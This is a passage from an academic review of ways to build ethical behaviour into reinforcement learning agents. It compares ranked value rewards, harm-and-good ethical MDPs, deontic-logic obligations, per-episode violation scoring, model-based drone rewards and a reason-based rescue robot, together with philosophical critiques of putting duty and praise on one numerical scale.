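(One sentence in the paper swaps −7.5 and −20, but the table follows the order in which the paper lists the values.) The ethical car scores 4 points lower on achievement, equivalent to about four extra steps, but never hits anyone or drives over a bump. A car learned this policy with Q-learning.

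The calculated weights are 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, so the most important value has the smallest weight. This is possible because the car can avoid every safety and comfort penalty at once. Swapping safety and comfort in the ranking would therefore lead to the same policy in this test. But if achievement came second, the car would have to drive over bumps whenever that made a safe trip faster.

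*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), a longer article on the same three values, reports that ethical behaviour depends on how those values are ranked. *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir) proposes using such methods in organisations with conflicting values, to design their protocols and train their members.

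Adding values also increases computation time. The 2023 paper includes timings for artificial grid worlds with one dimension for each value. With seven cells in each dimension, the algorithm took 6 seconds for four values, 49 seconds for five, 12 minutes for six and almost five hours for seven. Part of this increase comes from the grid, since each added dimension multiplies the number of states by seven. As before, computing the convex hull takes nearly all the time. Choosing the ethical policy and the weights takes a few hundredths of a second at most, so a designer who changes the ranking can get new weights almost at once.

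### What happens to duty and praise within a value

In the 2023 paper on ranked values, each value has a single reward, positive for praiseworthy acts and negative for blameworthy ones, so the definition of an ethical policy no longer has separate normative and evaluative parts. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues reason that one act can't both promote and demote the same value. That may be true, but the rewards for a policy's many acts add up, so praiseworthy acts can offset blameworthy ones. The car test doesn't show this effect because its safety and comfort rewards contain only penalties.

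The consequences are clearer for the penniless agent that could steal bread for two hungry people. If theft and feeding people both belong to a value such as care for others, stealing has the higher total and so ranks first on that value. Under the strict definition, stealing was at least never acceptable.

Merging the rewards for keeping norms and for praiseworthy acts into one reward per value also removes a distinction between judging acts as right and judging them as good. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* notes that goodness comes in degrees but rightness doesn't. Requiring a normative value of exactly zero reflected this, since a policy either met the requirement or didn't. With a merged reward, praiseworthy acts can offset the penalty for breaking a norm.

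The theorem allows a designer to restore the division by defining duty and praise as two separate values. If honesty, with its norm against theft, ranks above care, the agent does not take the bread. The designer could even rank achievement between duty and praise. The regimented policy in the litter game, which the original definition rejected, would then count as ethical.

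## 2023 to 2026: other ways to put duty and moral worth into a decision process

A designer who treats honesty and care as separate values, and ranks honesty higher, doesn't have to weigh a theft against a good deed. Other researchers have built such a separation into the model itself. *Processus de décision markoviens éthiques* (Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues, 2023) uses the same name, "ethical Markov decision process", for a model that keeps harm and good apart. Later work leaves out praise and either states duties as logical formulas or counts breaches in each run of a task.

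### Harm first, then good

Stojanovski and colleagues object to adding the normative and evaluative rewards together. If no ethical policy exists, a policy with many breaches and many good deeds can get the same score as one with few of each. Their model starts with a list of moral values, such as honesty, generosity and greed. The agent's ethical context marks each value as positive, negative or neutral. Obedience, for instance, may be positive for one agent and negative for another. Every transition gets a 1 for each value it promotes, a −1 for each value it betrays and a 0 for the rest.

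Counting these marks gives four separate rewards:

| | Promoting the value | Betraying the value |
|---|---|---|
| Positive value | Good caused ($G$) | Good undone ($G'$) |
| Negative value | Harm caused ($H$) | Harm repaired ($H'$) |

Each reward has its own discounted value under a policy. If the same letters stand for these values, the agent chooses its policy as follows:

1. Keep the policies with the lowest $H-(1-\varepsilon)H'$.
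2. Of these, keep the policies with the highest $G-(1+\varepsilon')G'$.
3. Of these, choose one with the highest individual value.

The small number $\varepsilon$ makes repair incomplete. Ignoring discounting, an agent that causes one unit of harm and then repairs it still has a harm score of $\varepsilon$, so it would have done better to cause none. The French paper only requires $\varepsilon$ to be positive, but a value above 1 would make repairing harm count against the agent. The English version, *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards* (Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues, 2024), requires both $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ to be less than 1. It also replaces the term "prevented" harm with "repaired" harm, and counts only harm that the agent caused earlier.

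Both papers compare three policies, each three steps long. The last column shows what the normative and evaluative rewards would add up to, again without discounting, if every harm had a penalty of 1 and every good deed a bonus of 1.

| Policy | Harm caused | Harm repaired | Good caused | Harm score | $R_N+R_E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Green | 2 | 1 | 2 | $1+\varepsilon$ | 0 |
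| Red | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Stojanovski and colleagues rank blue first, green second and red last, although red does the most good. Blue and red have the same sum. Neither blue nor red is an ethical policy in Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' sense, because blue is best only for the norms and red only for praise. Without $\varepsilon$, green would tie with blue on both harm and good.

The harm score can favor causing more harm and repairing it over causing less, although according to the French paper, causing less harm should matter more than repairing harm. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, an agent that causes two units of harm and repairs both scores 0.2, which is better than the score of 1 for an agent that causes one unit and leaves it.

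The two correction terms remove some of the incentives described earlier. If taking litter out of the wastebasket betrays cleanliness, doing so loses more than putting the litter back gains, so an agent no longer benefits from repeating the two acts endlessly. It also doesn't benefit from pushing people into a river and rescuing them, because harm ranks before good and the rescue makes up for only part of the harm.

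### Where duty goes in this model

The model has no separate category for duty. An offence, which earns zero under the normative and evaluative rewards, counts as harm if it promotes a negative value, and it then counts as much as a broken promise. Every value has the same importance. A designer who wants duties has to express them through harm and good, and Stojanovski and colleagues show how to do this for three ethical theories:

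- **Divine command theory** has forbidden states. Entering one causes harm, and leaving it repairs harm.
- **Prima facie duties** are actions that the agent must take in certain states. Neglecting a duty causes harm that the agent can't repair, and fulfilling it earns nothing.
- **Virtue ethics** has a set of transitions that a moral exemplar would make. Following them causes good. An agent that tries to follow them but fails by chance undoes good, and one that deliberately does something else also causes harm.

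The version with prima facie duties fits the idea that people deserve no praise for doing what everyone expects of them. The version with an exemplar makes praiseworthy acts compulsory, since declining to do what the exemplar would do counts as harm.

This choice affects the regimented policy in the litter game. Suppose hitting the other agent causes one unit of harm and using the wastebasket causes one unit of good. The regimented policy then causes no harm and passes the first step. But in the one-learner version of the game, it does only half as much good as the ethical policy, so the second step eliminates it. If an exemplar would use the wastebasket, the regimented policy fails the first step, because pushing the litter aside deliberately departs from the exemplar's conduct.

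To find the best policy, Stojanovski and colleagues first calculate each action's value for harm and keep only the best actions in each state. They then repeat the calculation on the remaining actions for good, and once more for the task. This method doesn't need an ethical weight or the existence condition, but it requires the transition probabilities in advance.

They tested the model on a simulated car that makes three trips through a town and chooses its speed on each road. The "price of morality" is the percentage of task value that the car loses by following a rule:

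| Rule | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High speed forbidden | 26% | 26% | 34% |
| Normal and high speed forbidden among many pedestrians | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both prohibitions | 36% | 37% | 44% |
| Duty to drive slowly among many pedestrians | 15% | 16% | 22% |
| Exemplar drives slowly among many pedestrians, otherwise at normal speed | 36% | 37% | 44% |

The two prohibitions together cause the same loss as the exemplar's conduct, as one would expect if both lead to the same driving. Oddly, though, forbidding higher speeds among pedestrians causes no loss, while a duty to drive slowly there causes a loss of at least 15%. Stojanovski and colleagues explain the absence of loss by saying that the prohibition doesn't exclude the car's best trajectories, but then the duty shouldn't either. The loss may therefore depend on how the designer encodes a rule as well as on what the rule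 requires.

A later version for several agents again allows some trade-offs between harm and good. In the slides *Un modèle éthique pour les MDP multi-agents*, Stojanovski gives values different weights and ranks them in levels. Within a level, the agent maximises good minus harm. Suppose Anna finds out that Bob is lying to Claire, and that truth and privacy are on the same level, with weights of 2 and 1. Telling Claire promotes truth but betrays privacy, for a total of 2 − 1 = 1, so Anna should tell her. Taking Bob's values into account could change the answer, because privacy matters more to him than truth. A designer who doesn't want good deeds to offset a breach would have to put those deeds on a lower level.

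### Obligations as logical formulas

In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) leave the task reward unchanged and write each duty as a formula. (Dargasz also keeps moral decisions apart from the task, but bases them on reasons.) In their main example, a drone carries biohazardous material across a windy city to a hospital. It earns 10 points for being at the hospital and loses 1 point anywhere else. Each move succeeds 70% of the time, and otherwise the wind pushes the drone in another direction. The drone should stay away from a children's playground, even though this makes the trip almost twice as long.

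Because of the wind, no policy can avoid the playground with a probability above 0.998. If a norm prohibited entering it, no policy would be ethical under the 2022 definition. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas instead include a probability in the obligation:

$$\otimes[\alpha\ \text{s-stit}: P_{\ge 0.75}(\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{playground})]$$

From the inside out, the parts of this formula mean:

- $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{playground}$: the drone never enters the playground.
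- $P_{\ge 0.75}$: the probability of this is at least 0.75.
- $\alpha\ \text{s-stit}$: the agent $\alpha$ sees to it by following some policy. ("Stit" is short for "sees to it that", and "s" for "strategic".)
- $\otimes$: the agent ought to do so.

In this logic, an agent ought to see to something if all its optimal policies ensure it, so its obligations follow from its rewards. In a smaller example, an agent can choose an action that guarantees outcome B, with an expected value of 7.5, or one that leads to outcome A, with a value of 7. The agent ought to see to B, but if A were worth 10, it ought to see to A instead. By the same rule, a large enough reward for flying over the playground would cancel the duty to avoid it, which few people would accept. The logic is more useful for testing whether a reward leads to the behaviour its designer wants than for defining duty.

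To check an obligation, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas compute an optimal policy and remove every action that isn't part of it. This leaves a process with random outcomes but no choices. A program called a model checker then calculates whether the formula inside the obligation holds. In a test with 50,000 states and more than three million transitions, the checks they list took 25 seconds or less.

The drone's optimal policy fails this check, because it almost always leads through the playground. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas then change the policy, not the reward. They compare three ways of doing so:

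| Method | Probability of avoiding the playground | Expected task value |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Near 0 | 142 |
| Mix the safest policy with the original one | Near 1 | About 110 |
| Make small changes that balance safety and task value | Near 1 | Just under 110 |
| Improve safety below the threshold and task value above it | About 0.75 | Almost 120 |

Adding a little of the original policy to the safest one makes the drone both less safe and slower, so the best mixture that meets the obligation is the safest policy by itself. The last method gains about 10 points by using all the permitted risk, which raises the chance of entering the playground from almost nothing to about one in four.

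Once the drone has reached the threshold, it has no incentive to be more careful. A penalty for entering the playground would always give it some incentive, but the drone might then take more risk for a faster trip. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say the threshold should come from a risk analysis and reflect how much risk the people concerned will accept.

### After a breach, and during learning

The formula also doesn't distinguish between entering the playground once and entering it ten times. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas specify what an agent should do after a failure by using contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply only when the agent has failed in another duty. In a variant of the example, the drone ought to reach a checkpoint, but the wind pushes it north towards the playground. It then ought to return to the start, with a probability of at least 0.6, so that it can try again. The normative reward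 has no special way to express this kind of duty, so a designer would have to add another norm whose condition includes the earlier failure.

Like rewards, formulas can cause problems when the past matters. Suppose the drone may fly over the playground only after its cargo has passed a safety inspection at the checkpoint. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found that visiting the checkpoint gave a task value of less than 40, so the drone did better by avoiding the playground. The value was so low because the state didn't record the visit, so the policy couldn't switch to the faster route afterwards. Similarly, Arnold and colleagues' robot couldn't tell which room it had come from.

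Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' guarantee doesn't rule out breaches during learning. In another experiment, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas addressed these by adding a shield, a program that blocks any action that would violate the obligation. The agent explored 24 random grids in which it earned points for collecting coins, but its obligation was to have a probability above 0.75 of avoiding them. When it improved only its task value while the shield was on, it never learned to avoid the coins by itself, and its average probability of meeting the obligation without the shield was below 0.2. Changing the policy to satisfy the obligation as well raised this probability towards the threshold.

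### Improving a policy without breaking the obligation

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, start from a policy that already satisfies the formula. Their example is a home care robot that should finish its tasks quickly. But breakfast should usually follow the shower, and medication should follow breakfast except on fasting days. The person may also linger over coffee. They think that designing a reward to balance these requirements has many pitfalls, and that a formula can state them more directly.

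Their algorithm goes through the states one by one. In each state, it switches to the action with the highest task value among those that keep the probability of satisfying the formula high enough, if that is an improvement. It stops when no such switch helps. Makarova and Abbas prove that the final policy satisfies the obligation and that no permitted change in a single state would improve it.

A policy that changes several actions at once may still be much better. In a test with six states, a robot had to reach a certain cell with a probability of at least 0.3. The best policy had a value of 78.71, but the algorithm stopped at one with a value of 26.03. Occasional random choices helped it move on from such policies. In a second test, where the robot had to avoid a hazard on the way to its goal, the algorithm found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs with its best setting. Q-learning on a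 weighted sum of rewards doesn't get stuck in this way.

Makarova and Abbas point out that their problem contains a second, hidden reward. In their logic, an agent satisfies an obligation by acting optimally for some moral reward, and then does as well as it can on its task. An ethical-optimal policy has the same two levels. But their approach doesn't require anyone to write down the moral reward, and they suspect that for some obligations no step-by-step reward would work.

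Neither paper accounts for praiseworthy acts. An agent either meets its obligation or doesn't, and beyond that it only pursues its task. If the obligation in the litter game is to hit nobody with probability 1, the regimented policy meets it and does better on the task than the ethical policy. A lower threshold could permit much worse behaviour. The unethical policy hits the other agent half the time, so an agent that chooses between the unethical and regimented policies by coin toss hits nobody with probability 0.75. It would meet a threshold like the drone's, and its individual value would be 3.05, more than twice the regimented policy's 1.43.

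### A good average and good conduct every time

A probability threshold limits how often violations occur, but a designer may also care how they are distributed across episodes. An episode is one complete run of a task, such as a game or a delivery. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) studies this distribution using penalties alone. An agent that commits one violation in every episode has the same average as an agent that commits ten in every tenth episode and none in the others.

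To distinguish between them, Singh and colleagues use a utility function $u$, which turns an episode's total task reward and total penalty, together written $\mathbf{G}$, into one score. They compare two ways of judging a policy:

$$u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}])\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})]$$

The left expression averages the totals and then scores the result, while the right one scores each episode and then averages the scores. If $u$ is a weighted sum, the two expressions are equal, so Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method can't distinguish between the two agents.

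Suppose an episode's task reward counts only if the agent commits at most one violation, and both agents earn 34 points in every episode. If the rule is applied to the averages, both agents score 34. If it is applied to each episode separately, the first agent scores 34 and the second scores 30.6, because the second gets nothing for every tenth episode.

Singh and colleagues use a smooth version of this rule. With $v$ violations and a task reward of $R$, an episode is worth

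$$\sigma\bigl(12(k+0.5-v)\bigr)R-cv$$

where $k$ is the number of violations they tolerate, $c$ is a charge for each violation, and $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. With $k=1$, $c=1$ and a task reward of 34, an episode is worth 34 with no violations, 32.9 with one and −1.9 with two. The strict version, with $k=0$ and $c=10$, makes even one violation worse than earning nothing.

During training, the agent receives the change in this score at each step. It also sees its running totals, because the best action may depend on how many violations it has already committed. Without discounting, the changes add up exactly to the episode's score. Singh and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which introduced an error of up to 3 or 4 points.

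### The survival game

The test environment is Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and fights monsters. Singh and colleagues added three rules: don't kill harmless creatures, don't harvest more than 8 units of wood, and don't kill hostile creatures from more than 5 tiles away. Each violation carries a penalty of 10. There is no reward for good deeds, so the agent can't earn one in unintended ways. The third rule hardly mattered, because agents rarely broke it even without a penalty.

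They compared four training methods:

- a fixed penalty, in some versions with the game ending after the first or fourth violation
- a weighted sum of the game reward and the penalty, with five different weights
- a limit on the average number of violations, with a penalty that rises automatically while the agent exceeds the limit
- the score for each episode

An agent without penalties earned 37.1 points and killed a harmless creature in 95% of its games. Every method could bring violations close to zero, but this lowered the score by 5 to 6 points. The methods differed when the agents could still commit some violations. The table compares agents with similar game rewards under the rule against killing, each tested in about 2,400 games.

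| Training method | Game reward | Games with a violation | Games with more than one | Average violations in the worst tenth of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for each episode, one violation tolerated | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Average limit of 0.5 violations | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum, ethical weight 0.1 | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The agent trained on the score for each episode killed one creature in more than half its games but almost never killed more than one. Its only advantage over the agent with the average limit is how its violations are spread across games, since it committed slightly more of them per step (0.0017 compared with 0.0016). The comparison is also a little unfair to the agent with the average limit, which was never required to stop at one violation per game.

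To check whether the running totals explained the result, Singh and colleagues gave them to an agent that used a weighted sum. Its worst games were about as bad as those of a similar agent without the totals, so the difference seems to come from the scoring rule. The gap was larger for the rule about wood. The agent trained on each episode's score broke that rule more than once in 10% of games, compared with 55% for the agent with the average limit, although one of the first agent's training runs failed.

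Tolerating more violations didn't increase the game reward. It was 34.2 with one tolerated violation, 34.0 with two and 33.2 with four. An agent allowed to kill four creatures can still kill only one, so with perfect training it shouldn't score lower than an agent limited to one. The drop could come from the discounting error, or from chance, since each setting had only three training runs.

Whether the regimented policy scores highest depends on whether the designer tolerates a violation. With no tolerance and no discounting, it scores 15.5 in the litter game, compared with 15 for the ethical policy and about 3.5 for the unethical one. But the game has only one piece of litter, so the unethical agent can hit someone at most once per round. If the designer tolerates one violation and deducts 1 point for it, the unethical policy scores highest, at about 16.5.

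### What this means for the two-part reward

If the normative value is zero, no path contains a breach, so the average cannot conceal bad episodes. The spread of breaches across episodes matters when some breaches are unavoidable and the designer uses the 2021 definition, which requires only the smallest expected penalty. It also matters for tests that accept a small shortfall, as in the apple game. An average shortfall of 4 points may mean that agents misbehave slightly in every game or badly in a few.

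Praise can vary between rounds even if the agent never breaks a norm. The regimented agent earns praise in only half its rounds. It would meet a minimum praise of 1.2 if the minimum applied to the average across rounds, but would fail in half its rounds if the minimum applied to each one.

Averaging over episodes is easier to defend for praise than for breaches. Sparing a creature today doesn't undo killing one yesterday, but someone who declines to volunteer one week and volunteers twice the next has hardly done anything wrong. A designer could therefore limit breaches in each episode and let praise add up across episodes. This would be less suitable where somebody depends on the good deed every time, because an apple gatherer who starves in one game gains nothing from a double donation in the next.

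## 2025 to 2026: whether breaches and good deeds can share one numerical scale

The ethical reward $R_N+R_E$ puts breaches and good deeds on one scale, with breaches below zero and good deeds above it. A designer who instead limits breaches in every episode but lets praise add up treats them as different kinds of quantity. Some philosophers doubt that "forbidden" and "good" belong on one scale. Other critics object that designers make the numbers up, or that an agent can earn every reward without responding to what makes an act right.

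### Right and wrong don't come in degrees

Berker's *The Deontic, the Evaluative, and the Fitting* (2022) lists five differences between deontic categories, such as required and forbidden, and evaluative ones, such as good and bad.

| | Required, permitted, forbidden | Good, neutral, bad |
|---|---|---|
| Duals, definable through each other by negation | Yes | No |
| Polar opposites | No | Yes |
| Gradable | No | Yes |
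| Neutral state | No | Yes |
| Dependent on the alternatives | Yes | No |

An act is required exactly when omitting it is not permitted. "Good" has no counterpart related to it in this way, because doing something can be good even when not doing it isn't bad. Also, an act that isn't permitted is forbidden, but an act that isn't good may be neutral rather than bad. Berker, in *Is There Anti-Fittingness?*, calls badness "anti-goodness, not non-goodness".

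Unlike goodness, being required doesn't come in degrees, and there is no neutral point between required and forbidden. If you can save somebody's life with either of two antidotes, giving the first is neither required nor forbidden, but it isn't halfway between them. Berker criticises a much-cited psychology study that asked people to rate acts on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory), where it is hard to say what a 3 would mean.

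Horton's collapsing building example illustrates the last row. Saving only one child is wrong because you could have saved both, but the other child's presence doesn't make saving the first any less good.

Aleks Knoks and Marija Slavkovik apply these distinctions to learning agents in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*. Their version of the table reverses the row about alternatives, apparently by mistake, but their argument depends on the row about degrees. Because rewards come in degrees, they can't represent an act as wrong, only how good or bad it is, or perhaps how strong a reason there is for or against it. Right and wrong apply to policies, and to acts as parts of policies, so a step with a negative reward can still be right if the best policy includes it.

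On this account, a penalty of 10 for throwing litter at someone represents how bad the act is, but not that it is forbidden. Adding $R_N$ to $R_E$ is then coherent, because it subtracts an amount of badness from an amount of goodness, but nothing in the sum represents duty.

Duty does appear elsewhere in Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' model. Their penalty function treats an obligation as a prohibition on every other act, which applies Berker's first difference. Their 2022 test for norms, $V_N=0$, also has no degrees. Adding the two rewards undermines this test, because the reward for a praiseworthy act can offset the penalty for a breach and bring the total to zero. Setting every penalty to 1 doesn't remove the degrees, because the penalties for several breaches still add up.

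The evaluative reward has a similar problem. Its definition refers to praise, and Berker puts words such as "blameworthy" in a third family, the fitting, which also includes "warranted" and "justified". Knoks and Slavkovik think that rewards can't express fittingness, because it has no degrees. That seems doubtful for praise, since people do call one act more praiseworthy than another. But comparisons don't guarantee a numerical scale because, as Berker points out, they may form cycles or leave many pairs unranked. If returning a lost wallet and comforting a stranger aren't equally praiseworthy, but neither is more praiseworthy than the other, no pair of bonuses is correct.

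### What the distinctions imply for earlier models

Knoks and Slavkovik say that a designer needs a separate moral reward before calling any policy moral or immoral. Noothigattu and colleagues' Pac-Man doesn't have one, because its inferred reward also includes points for playing well.

They view Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' approach more favorably, although they discuss only the later version with ranked values, which doesn't use $R_N+R_E$. Separate rewards allow an act to be good in one respect and bad in another, as a run is good for your health but uncomfortable. But they object that the ranking is the same in every situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise might matter more than someone's welfare.

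Knoks and Slavkovik also object to treating achievement, the agent's own task, as a moral value. If achievement ranks above some other value, the agent will sometimes choose the policy that is better for its task over the one that is morally better. They describe this as training the agent to behave immorally at times.

That conclusion depends on an assumption about duty. They treat the policy that maximises the moral reward as the most moral one, and call it both morally best and morally right. This is the good-ought tie-up again, under which no policy can be permissible but less than the best. An agent that ranks its task below duty but above praiseworthy acts will pass up some good deeds, but if those deeds are supererogatory, it does nothing wrong by passing them up.

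### Whether only the ordering matters

A defender of summing the two rewards can reply that a reward is only a tool for selecting policies. It doesn't have to measure wrongness, as long as the right policy gets the highest total.

Horton's case is a good test of this reply. Let the bonuses be Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz's favouring scores, 5 for saving one child and 10 for saving both. A norm prohibits saving only one when you could save both, and the penalty for breaking it is $p$. Losing the use of your arms reduces your individual reward by 12 points.

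| | Save nobody | Save one | Save both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | 0 | −12 | −12 |
| Ethical reward | 0 | $5-p$ | 10 |
| Total, ethical weight 1 | 0 | $-7-p$ | −2 |
| Total, ethical weight 2 | 0 | $-2-2p$ | 8 |

The agent saves nobody at weights below 1.2 and saves both at weights above 1.2. It never saves only one, even if $p$ is zero, because saving both involves the same sacrifice and earns more. So the agent always does something permissible, although no number in the table represents permissibility.

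However, the ethical reward ranks the three acts poorly. If $p$ is below 5, saving one child, which is wrong, ranks above saving nobody, which is permissible. If $p$ is above 5, letting both children die ranks above saving one. No single number can rank the acts both by permissibility and by how much good they do, and a pass mark fails here for the same reason.

The existence condition holds here because saving both breaks no norm and earns the most praise. It guarantees that the act with the highest ethical reward is the ethical one, but not that the other acts are in the right order. That is enough for an agent that finds the best policy, but less reassuring for agents such as Mayoral-Macau and colleagues' apple gatherers, which passed the test if their ethical total was close enough to the reference.

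If no ethical policy exists, as in the example of the stolen bread, the sizes of the rewards also determine which policy ranks first. The designer may still be able to find reward sizes that produce the right order, but has to know that order beforehand, so someone must already have made the moral judgement.

### Where the numbers come from

In *ME*, Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025) object that programmers set moral penalties by intuition and adjust them by trial and error. They ask why a medical drone should lose 10 points rather than 50 for a one-minute delay, and whether the same penalty would work in another environment. In the research they cite, penalties for a self-driving car's collision range from 10 to 1,000, and experts needed four attempts on average to design a reward for a 4-by-4 grid. The paper includes Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues among those who set penalties by hand.

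The ethical embedding answers only part of this objection, because it calculates the ethical weight but leaves the designer to choose the penalties and bonuses that the weight multiplies. If the existence condition holds, the sizes of the penalties don't affect which policies are ethical, but the relative sizes of the bonuses do. For example, if an agent has time either to soothe a crying baby or to help an elderly person across the road, but not both, the act with the larger bonus is the only ethical choice. This reflects Berker's distinction, since the designer has to know how praiseworthy an act is, but only whether it is forbidden.

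Rigley and colleagues propose replacing hand-set numbers with mathematical models that specialists already use. The reward for entering a state $s'$ becomes

$$R(s,a,s')=\begin{cases}c & \text{if } s' \text{ is the goal}\\ \mu(s') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is the model's estimate of the harm or benefit involved. For a drone carrying a defibrillator to someone in cardiac arrest, they use the expected chance of survival after $t$ minutes, $0.549\,t^{-0.584}$. A delay from one minute to two lowers this chance from 55% to 37%, while a delay from five to six lowers it only from 21% to 19%. A flat penalty for each minute would treat the two delays alike.

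An experiment tested this idea with three simulated drones, each with its own five grids of 20 by 20 cells. To compare the rewards, each drone was trained on each of its grids once with a model-based reward and once with each of five hand-set rewards, for 90 training runs in all.

| Drone's task | Basis of the model | Result with the model-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping aid after a disaster | Predicted deaths, people affected and damage costs | More total damage relieved than the hand-set average in four of five grids |
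| Crossing a game reserve | Populations of predators and prey | No wildlife disturbed in any grid |
| Delivering a defibrillator | Patient's chance of survival | Above the hand-set average, equal to the best |

The hand-set rewards gave very different results between attempts, which supports the complaint about intuition. In the disaster test, though, the best hand-set rewards sometimes did better than the model. In the defibrillator test, a penalty of 1 per step worked as well as the model because the drone only had to take the shortest route.

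The comparison also favours the models, because Rigley and colleagues judged the drones largely by the quantities that the models calculate. For example, a drone trained to maximise expected survival should do well on that measure. A single programmer designed all the hand-set rewards, and the model-based drones still needed a hand-set reward of 50 for reaching the goal.

Some moral choices remain hidden in the models. For the disaster drone, Rigley and colleagues multiply predicted deaths, people affected and damage costs, assuming that all three are equally important. Doubling the expected property damage therefore has the same effect on the product as doubling the expected deaths. Researchers can use a disaster model to predict both figures, but not to justify weighing them equally.

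The models also don't separate duties from praiseworthy acts. Rigley and colleagues associate avoiding delay with the principle of doing no harm, and increasing the patient's chance of survival with the principle of doing good. Both principles enter the reward through the same survival curve. The curve could help a designer set the size of the bonus for a fast delivery, but it doesn't show how late a delivery must be to breach a duty.

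### Acting for a reason

Better numbers wouldn't satisfy a critic who thinks the agent should also act for the right reason. Knoks and Slavkovik compare someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying with someone who donates because most doctors have brown eyes. Both donate, but only the first responds correctly to the situation. If asked to justify its action, an agent trained by reward could say only that it maximised the reward.

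Dargasz designed an agent that derives its duties from reasons before it acts. Its reasons are default rules, which hold unless something overrides them, in a system adapted from the philosopher John Horty. The robot in the bridge environment learns two:

- if someone is on the bridge, don't push them off, and
- if someone is in the water, rescue them.

At each step, the robot works as follows:

1. It lists the morally relevant facts, such as "someone is in the water".
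2. It finds the rules that apply to these facts and checks whether any action satisfies all of them.
3. If none does, it follows the rule with the higher priority, or picks one at random if it hasn't learned a priority.
4. If it now has a duty to rescue someone, a neural network trained for rescues takes control.
5. If its only duty is not to push anyone, a filter blocks the actions that might do so, and the robot chooses the best remaining action for its delivery.

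The robot learns the rules from a "moral judge". When the robot neglects a duty, the judge names the duty and the fact that created it. The robot then adds the corresponding rule and ranks it above the rules it just followed. Dargasz hopes that people will eventually act as the judge, but in the tests the judge was a program with fixed rules that ranked rescuing above not pushing.

These rules resemble the norms of 2020, but they are ranked instead of carrying penalties. A designer using norms can therefore also point to the condition that made an act wrong. The two approaches differ most when duties conflict, because a reward-trained agent compares totals while Dargasz's robot follows its ranking.

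### What happened on the bridge

The main test is a 7-by-7 grid with one bridge. One person crosses the bridge while another walks along the far shore and falls into the water. Dargasz compared the reason-based robot with the one trained using Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method, over 1,000 games each.

| | Reason-based robot | Reward-trained robot |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
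| Games in which someone needed rescue | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

More people needed rescue in the reward-trained robot's games because it waited for someone to fall, while the reason-based robot often ended the game before then by delivering its package. All 44 pushes happened in games where the reason-based robot's duties conflicted. It knocked someone off the bridge while hurrying to a rescue, as its ranking required. The reward-trained robot waited a moment for the bridge to clear and still arrived in time.

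The reward-trained robot got better results. Dargasz objects that it had learned how long people stay afloat in this simulation, and that these times might differ elsewhere. The judge didn't know the times, so putting the rescue first was reasonable. The objection is a fair warning about relying on one simulation, but Dargasz accepts that training with varying drowning times could also solve the problem.

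The reason-based robot, on the other hand, ignores risks even when they matter. In another test, its duties conflicted at the start of each game, and a collision pushed the person off the bridge half the time. When someone in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the robot made 761 rescues in 1,000 games and pushed 456 people. When the chance was 30%, it made only 413 rescues and pushed 450 people. Dargasz considers this constancy an advantage, since a change from 10% to 11% shouldn't suddenly reverse a robot's priorities, but agrees that a larger change might justify reversing them. One proposed remedy is to let the ranking depend on whether the expected success of a later rescue exceeds a threshold. Somebody would have to choose that threshold, so the problem of hand-set numbers would return. Without such a remedy, Knoks and Slavkovik's objection to fixed rankings also applies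 to this robot.

The separate parts made the reason-based robot easier to adapt. When Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, both robots failed at most rescues. The reason-based robot needed only a new rescue network, while the other needed a new ethical weight and complete retraining. On a 9-by-9 grid with three bridges, the calculation of the ethical weight hadn't finished after two hours, but the reason-based robot still learned its task.

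However, reasons and learning can't be entirely separated. In one test, a person permanently blocked the shorter of two bridges. A robot that had learned its route without the filter kept trying to cross there and never delivered its package. It found the other bridge only when it trained with the filter on.

The rescue network also learned from rewards, so the robot's reasons determined only that it should rescue people, not how. The judge expected it to start with whoever had fallen in first, but the reward required only that nobody remain in the water. The robot therefore started with the nearest person, who was sometimes someone it had just pushed in. An observer can see why the robot began a rescue, but the only explanation for how it carried out the rescue is again that it maximised a reward.

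### No reasons beyond duty

Dargasz's architecture can't represent acts beyond duty, because every rule concludes with an obligation. Olivia, for example, has a good reason to invite her widowed neighbour to a baseball game, but she isn't required to. If her reason were a default rule, the robot would have to invite the neighbour unless a higher-ranked duty prevented it. Without the rule, the robot would have no reason to invite her.

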